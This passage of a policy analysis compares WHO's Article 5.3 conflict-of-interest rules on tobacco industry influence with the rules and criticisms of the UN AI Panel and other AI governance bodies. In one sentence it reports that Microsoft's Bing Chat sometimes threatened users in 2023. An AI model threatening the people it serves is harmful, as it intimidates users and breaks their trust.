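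The guidelines include both disclosure and exclusion rules. The disclosure rules cover lobbying registers and published records of meetings. Under the exclusion rules, people who work for the industry, or for an organisation that furthers its interests, should not sit on a government body that sets tobacco control policy or join a delegation to a treaty meeting. Governments may either prohibit industry political donations or require full disclosure of them, taking their constitutions into account.

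The case for exclusion rests on the principle of irreconcilable conflict. Disclosure is useful when an adviser broadly shares a body's aims but has an interest that may bias some judgements. A cigarette company loses customers when tobacco control succeeds, so disclosing its interest does not make it helpful in deciding how to reduce smoking.

The United States took the other approach in a 2009 law that gave the industry non-voting seats on the committee that advises the Food and Drug Administration on tobacco. *Compromise or Capitulation* called this a violation of Article 5.3, but also noted that the United States had signed the treaty without ratifying it and so was not a party. Everyone on the committee knows whom the industry's representatives speak for, but those representatives still take part in its discussions.

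Exclusion also gives companies more reason to speak through somebody else, because they cannot speak openly. In 2000, BAT defended its use of third parties on those grounds. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that the industry increasingly works through third parties and front groups, and approaches officials outside health ministries who know little about Article 5.3. An exclusion rule can cover these third parties only if somebody uncovers their connection to the industry, so it still depends on disclosure.

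The parties ran into this problem when they tried to keep the industry out of their own meetings. Since 2018 each party has had to state that it observed Article 5.3 when choosing its delegates and was "mindful" of the guidelines on industry employees and state-owned companies. The sentence governments must submit, reproduced in Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*, gives no details of any delegate's interests. Members of the public, journalists and observer organisations must declare any conflicts of interest, according to *Safeguarding public health from Big Tobacco at COP10 & MOP3* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group Corporate Accountability.

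### How governments have applied it

The broadest survey is the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), which covers 100 countries. It was published by STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies. Mary Assunta of the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, in Bangkok, wrote the Index, a civil-society review of how well governments apply Article 5.3. Governments receive points for failings such as letting the industry into policymaking, meeting it without transparency or accepting its donations.

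Scores worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. A higher score means more interference, and scores ranged from 14 for Brunei to 98 for the Dominican Republic. Switzerland, where Zeltner had directed the health office, had the second-worst score, followed by the United States. None of the three countries with the worst scores had joined the treaty, but that does not show that membership protects a government, since countries where the industry is strong may be less likely to join.

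The Index measures compliance better than influence. A minister who tours a cigarette factory has broken with the guidelines whether or not policy changes afterwards. The Index reports that at least ten governments delayed or did not increase tobacco taxes and attributes this to industry pressure, but finance ministers may have had other reasons. The Bangkok centre that produces the Index also advises governments on how to comply, in Sy's *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (2025), so it is assessing governments against a policy it promotes.

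Even so, some of the counts require little judgement. Nine countries had written Article 5.3 into their tobacco control laws, most recently Peru, while others relied on codes or circulars. Only 14 of the 100 countries had a register of lobbyists. Assunta (2025) noted in *Public Health Besieged by Industry Interference* that the treaty had 183 parties by then.

In academic research, *Norms, rules and policy tools* also describes compliance with Article 5.3 as fragmented and inconsistent. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy*, a study of six European countries, found that governments disagreed about what the article requires. They tended to read it strictly where health groups dominated tobacco policy, and to treat it mostly as a matter of transparency where the industry did. The study predicts that a weak reading will lead to weaker laws, but the influence could also run the other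 way, because a government already close to the industry has reason to prefer a weak reading.

The most serious recent accusation concerns the treaty's own conference in Panama in February 2024. The Examination, a non-profit newsroom, alleged in the headline of an investigation that "industry capture of Filipino officials" had helped to deadlock the negotiations. Corporate Accountability (2025) cites the investigation in a campaign sheet for delegates. The parties did adopt decisions on environmental harm and the liability of tobacco companies, so the deadlock was only partial. But the conference normally works by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a proposal.

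The charge of capture is harder to assess, because the Philippines grows tobacco and its delegates could have resisted stricter rules to protect farmers. Philippine law makes the two motives even harder to tell apart, because the Tobacco Regulation Act of 2003 gives the tobacco industry a seat on the government committee that carries out the act. The 2008 guidelines advise against this, but a government can defend it by citing the words "in accordance with national law". The evidence for the delegation's role in the deadlock is therefore stronger than the evidence for the motive given in the headline.

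### Governments that own tobacco companies

The treaty excludes industry representatives, but its parties include China and Japan, whose governments are in the tobacco business themselves. China's state monopoly is the world's largest cigarette maker, and Japanese law requires the government to hold more than a third of Japan Tobacco's shares. According to the Index, Japan Tobacco International lobbied Japanese embassies in at least seven countries to promote its business.

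Under the guidelines, governments may keep their tobacco companies but should separate the companies' management from tobacco control and leave company representatives off delegations. A conflict of interest remains, because a finance official whose ministry receives the dividends can still join a delegation if they don't work for the company. Excluding these governments would remove the country with the most smokers from a treaty meant to reduce smoking, so the parties have accepted a conflict of interest in governments that they would not accept in a company's employee.

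### Evidence on less harmful products

Critics also object that exclusion cuts governments off from evidence about products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which may harm smokers less than cigarettes do. Much of the research on these products comes from their manufacturers.

The companies have an interest in this argument and have funded others who make it. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president, Derek Yach, had run WHO's Tobacco Free Initiative under Brundtland, and the guidelines' reading list includes an article he co-wrote about the industry's use of science. Some researchers without industry money also think WHO is too hostile to these products, so the funding is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

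*Heated tobacco products* argues that governments can regulate the new products under the treaty as they do other tobacco, and that they must not join the industry's "harm reduction" programmes. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* warns that investment in e-cigarettes could let tobacco companies regain access to the policymakers who had shut them out.

Governments can keep companies away from decisions and still use their data. Under the guidelines, governments should demand accurate information from the industry, and separate guidelines on product contents call for companies to hand over test results. The European study found that in Finland and Ireland, companies could respond to public consultations but not negotiate. A few interviewees said the responses were sometimes useful on practical points.

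The objection is stronger against a decision the parties made in 2018, which encouraged governments to consider policies against using research from institutions with tobacco industry funding in policymaking. A government that adopted such a policy would be rejecting studies because of who funded the institution, even if the data were public and other scientists had reproduced the results.

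## Comparing the WHO case with international AI bodies

### Who compares AI companies with tobacco companies

Writers on AI policy rarely cite the Zeltner report. Most compare AI companies with tobacco companies in general, usually when discussing universities or national regulators.

In academic work, the comparison largely began with Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which cites the tobacco treaty. They asked readers to imagine a health policy conference funded largely by tobacco companies. They argued that under Article 5.3 of the treaty, policymakers would not go to the conference's speakers for advice, yet AI researchers accept the same arrangement with technology companies.

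"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics, 33 had funding that could be established, and 19 of those 33 had received money directly from a large technology company. Counting graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, raised the number to 32 of the 33. These four elite universities do not represent the whole field, and a former Google intern may not care how the company does today.

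Abdalla and Abdalla did not accuse technology companies of trying to distort research. They noted that the tobacco companies' intentions are known only because lawsuits exposed their files. They also said they chose the tobacco analogy partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after colleagues had assumed that peer review would protect them from their funders' influence. Because the analogy is partly rhetorical, each similarity needs to be checked separately.

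*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) focuses more on delay. Tobacco companies used to argue that governments should wait for better evidence before acting, and some opponents of AI regulation now argue the same. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included a Meta vice-president and several founders of AI start-ups. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

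These jobs were publicly known, so omitting them was less serious than the secret payments to Vettorazzi, but a policymaker who read only the article would not have learned of them. Casper and colleagues also cautioned that the people asking for more evidence are a diverse group. Many have no stake in an AI company, and a person's motive cannot be inferred from the argument alone.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) makes the stronger accusation that companies are already manipulating research on digital technology, and argues that lenient rules on disclosing funding make this easier.

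### What a count of news stories can show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to catalogue the AI industry's tactics. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. An instance is a label attached to an article, so two articles about the same lobbying campaign could each add one to the total.

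The researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had shared among themselves and deliberately focused on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the Reuters stories, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

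Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which is normal, but another team could easily have arrived at a different total.

Several of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing copyright or privacy law, are not attempts to influence a public body. Birhane and colleagues stated that they were not measuring how much capture occurs or what causes it.

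A bigger problem for the comparison with WHO is that journalists can report only what they have found out. A search of the news in 1993 would presumably have found nothing about Vettorazzi's payments from CORESTA. The study is good evidence that AI companies use many tactics in public and that governments often repeat the companies' arguments, but it has little chance of detecting the hidden sponsorship that most worried the Zeltner committee.

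### The rules of the UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel is a closer match for WHO's expert committees, because governments created it to give them scientific advice. Under Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel is to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It cannot set rules. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers or governments.

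Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify who decides whether a conflict is too serious, or when a member should stay out of a discussion. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Company employees may serve, but UN employees may not. Companies and foundations may give money as long as their contributions are public.

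Some of these gaps began in the negotiations. Oweke, who had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The UN AI Panel has to write its own rules on conflicts of interest, whereas a plenary of governments decides them at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

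Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists people working for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Several others have founded or run smaller technology businesses, and one founded Alibaba's cloud computing arm before moving to a Chinese research laboratory, so four is the minimum number of members with commercial ties to AI. The page's short biographies do not show who owns shares, receives company grants or works as a consultant.

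According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, members' duty to disclose and their service in a personal capacity help keep the advice impartial, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. A Meta researcher serving in a personal capacity does not have to speak for Meta but still draws a salary from the company.

The EU chose stricter rules for the scientific panel that helps it enforce the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) wants those experts to be independent of any AI provider and their declarations of interest to be public. Experts must update the declarations when their circumstances change, and the Commission's AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had urged the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*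 (2024). The EU has more reason to be strict, because its experts' work can lead to action against particular companies. But its rules show that a public body can recruit AI experts without accepting company employees or keeping declarations secret.

### The criticism of July 2026

The UN AI Panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Within days, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that nobody outside the UN could check the Panel's independence. The Panel's report named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues added that this was "not evidence of capture".

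Tucker and colleagues also criticized how the Panel had chosen its topics. The report gave more space to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use, which matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The Panel had not explained this choice, so readers could not tell whether it reflected the evidence or the members' interests, though Tucker and colleagues did not doubt those members' integrity. It is not clear that AI companies would want an emphasis on catastrophic risk, so this part of the criticism is weak evidence of industry influence.

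Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who build it. Salvaggio found the same tendency in official definitions going back to 2019, so the wording can be explained without company employees on the Panel, even though it might suit companies that want to avoid blame.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The UN's acknowledgement, as the headline describes it, strengthens the case for publishing declarations of interest, since a list of employers would not reveal such ties. A conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding. That month, the UN's members page contained no declarations, and the Panel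 does not appear to have published conflict-of-interest rules since.

### The routes of influence compared

**Advisers.** WHO did not know that CORESTA was paying Vettorazzi. The UN publicly names the companies that employ four of the Panel's members, and its rules entitle it to know about their other interests. Governments reading the Panel's reports know less about the members' interests than the UN does. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, but one who drafted a passage about an employer's products could have more influence than a single vote. None of the Panel's critics discussed here has documented an attempt to exert such influence.

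Companies have formal roles at other international bodies too. In *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, McNeil lists a digital partnership at the Council of Europe, a business group at the OECD's digital policy committee and a business council at UNESCO. UNESCO credits the private sector with an "instrumental role" in constructing its recommendation on AI ethics. The guidelines on Article 5.3 would rule out such partnerships with a tobacco company.

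McNeil argues that companies have used these roles to promote market-led rules that suit them. UNESCO's statement is better evidence than a company's claim of influence, because it comes from the body that was supposedly influenced. But it does not identify any provision that the companies changed, and governments that hope for investment may prefer market-led rules even without pressure from companies.

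WHO's tobacco programme depended on money from one foundation and lost it without an explanation. The UN AI Panel has four named donors, none of which is an AI developer. Because the amounts they gave are missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel could survive losing one of them.

The Omidyar Network's money comes from the technology industry, but this does not reliably predict its recipients' opinions. The network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, and a related Omidyar organisation supports Birhane's laboratory.

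IARC recruited its own patients for the passive-smoking study, so tobacco companies could not supply the data and had to try to influence how people interpreted it. The UN AI Panel's job is to summarise existing research, much of which comes from the companies whose products it assesses. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel's preliminary report warned about developers testing their own systems but relied on developers' benchmark scores for its claims about what AI can do.

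Companies can also decide what others can study. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents, reported by Reuters in 2020, in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on AI. Oweke adds that industry funding draws researchers towards commercial uses of AI and away from its effects on society.

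Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would inherit these biases if it relied on company evidence. That reliance therefore looks like a more serious weakness than the presence of the four company employees, and declarations of interest would do little to correct it.

**Technical standards.** CORESTA wanted a favourable international limit for pesticide residues because manufacturers could then rely on it. Standards under the EU's AI Act are similarly useful, because a company that follows the official ones is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Companies openly help write these standards. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory as evidence that the industry has too much influence over this work. Seats on a standards committee give companies a chance to influence the text, but showing that they succeeded would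 require tracing a change to the people who asked for it.

Birhane and colleagues also describe how successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written with industry participation, became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. The companies may well have caused this, but some European governments also wanted lighter rules. In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory used documents it had obtained to accuse technology companies of working through "covert groups" and experts they funded. This alleged conduct is closer to the tobacco companies' use of front groups than anything the critics have documented at the UN AI Panel.

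### Where the industries differ

Cigarette companies lose when tobacco control succeeds, but AI companies do not necessarily lose when the UN AI Panel does its job well, because the Panel has to assess the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Abdalla and Abdalla accepted that people largely regard the big technology companies as having done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. The principle of irreconcilable conflict behind the Article 5.3 guidelines therefore does not apply to AI as a whole. It fits narrower questions better, such as whether a company's new model is too dangerous to release.

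AI companies also have information that assessors need. Outsiders can buy a cigarette and test it, but they cannot examine how a company trained a model unless the company lets them. This is a reason to involve the companies and also a source of their power. AI meets three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms control most of the resources.

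Some AI executives have asked for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, suggested to US senators in 2023 that the government license powerful models. At WHO's hearings in 2000, most tobacco companies instead defended self-regulation. The contrast is partial, because Birhane and colleagues also found articles in which the AI industry accepted the need for rules but preferred voluntary pledges. The useful test of a company's support for regulation is whether it supports a specific binding rule that would cost it money.

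The most important difference for judging the evidence is that AI has no equivalent of the Minnesota archive. Leaks and freedom-of-information requests have produced some documents, but those obtained through requests mostly show what companies chose to send to officials, and seldom what executives were planning among themselves. Without such internal records, nobody can establish that AI companies have run a campaign like the one at WHO, but the lack of proof is poor evidence that they haven't.

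### Exclusion or managed participation

Abdalla and Abdalla favoured separation over disclosure, arguing that disclosing a conflict only tells people a problem exists. They wanted anyone who claims to study the effects of a company's technology to be financially independent of that company. Corporate Accountability has promoted Article 5.3 as a precedent for keeping fossil fuel companies out of climate policy and drug companies out of a pandemic treaty. The same reasoning would bar AI companies from bodies that assess AI.

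How well this would work depends on whom the rule excludes. A rule covering every past grant, job and internship would have disqualified 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose histories Abdalla and Abdalla could trace. A rule against current company employees would exclude far fewer people. The UN received over 2,600 applications for 40 places, so it could probably have replaced four people easily. The resolution also allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally, so company scientists could explain their systems to the Panel without helping to write its conclusions.

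The case for keeping people who build advanced systems as members is that they may notice mistakes outsiders would miss and may know which questions to ask. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* concludes that other industries may not need the near-total restrictions placed on tobacco, but that transparency and the protection of public policy are necessary everywhere.

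Tucker and colleagues proposed published declarations of interests, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. They did not ask the UN to remove anyone. Other bodies already have some of these measures. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and WHO now discloses experts' interests before meetings. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

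The UN AI Panel's published rules so far fall short of managed participation, because they require members to disclose their interests to the UN without specifying what happens next. The Panel could fix much of this without reopening the resolution. If it published the declarations and required company employees to withdraw from judgements about their employers, those employees could still contribute on most subjects. If members refused to publish their interests, the argument for excluding current company employees would be much stronger.

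### Influence from governments

Governments agreed during the negotiations that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but disagreed about how independent it should be of governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over its administration and more involvement in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General selects the members, giving due consideration to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appoints them.

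Some members also have official roles at home. One chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the Panel's donors. Another chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and works for Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. A rule aimed only at private companies would miss interests of this kind, although these roles do not show that a government has directed a member's work.

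At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The UN AI Panel's findings do not need UN approval, which protects its scientists but gives governments less reason to feel bound by the findings. Tucker and colleagues still worried about the Panel's secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. That office has its own policies to promote, and Oweke writes that governments had not wanted it to coordinate the secretariat. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work.

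Governments may also want what AI companies want. Birhane and colleagues found officials repeating the industry's arguments about competitiveness and red tape, and many governments are counting on AI for economic growth. China and Japan have a comparable stake in tobacco through the companies they own, and the tobacco treaty still lets them negotiate. Even if the UN barred company employees from the Panel, governments could still nominate experts who share their hopes for the industry.
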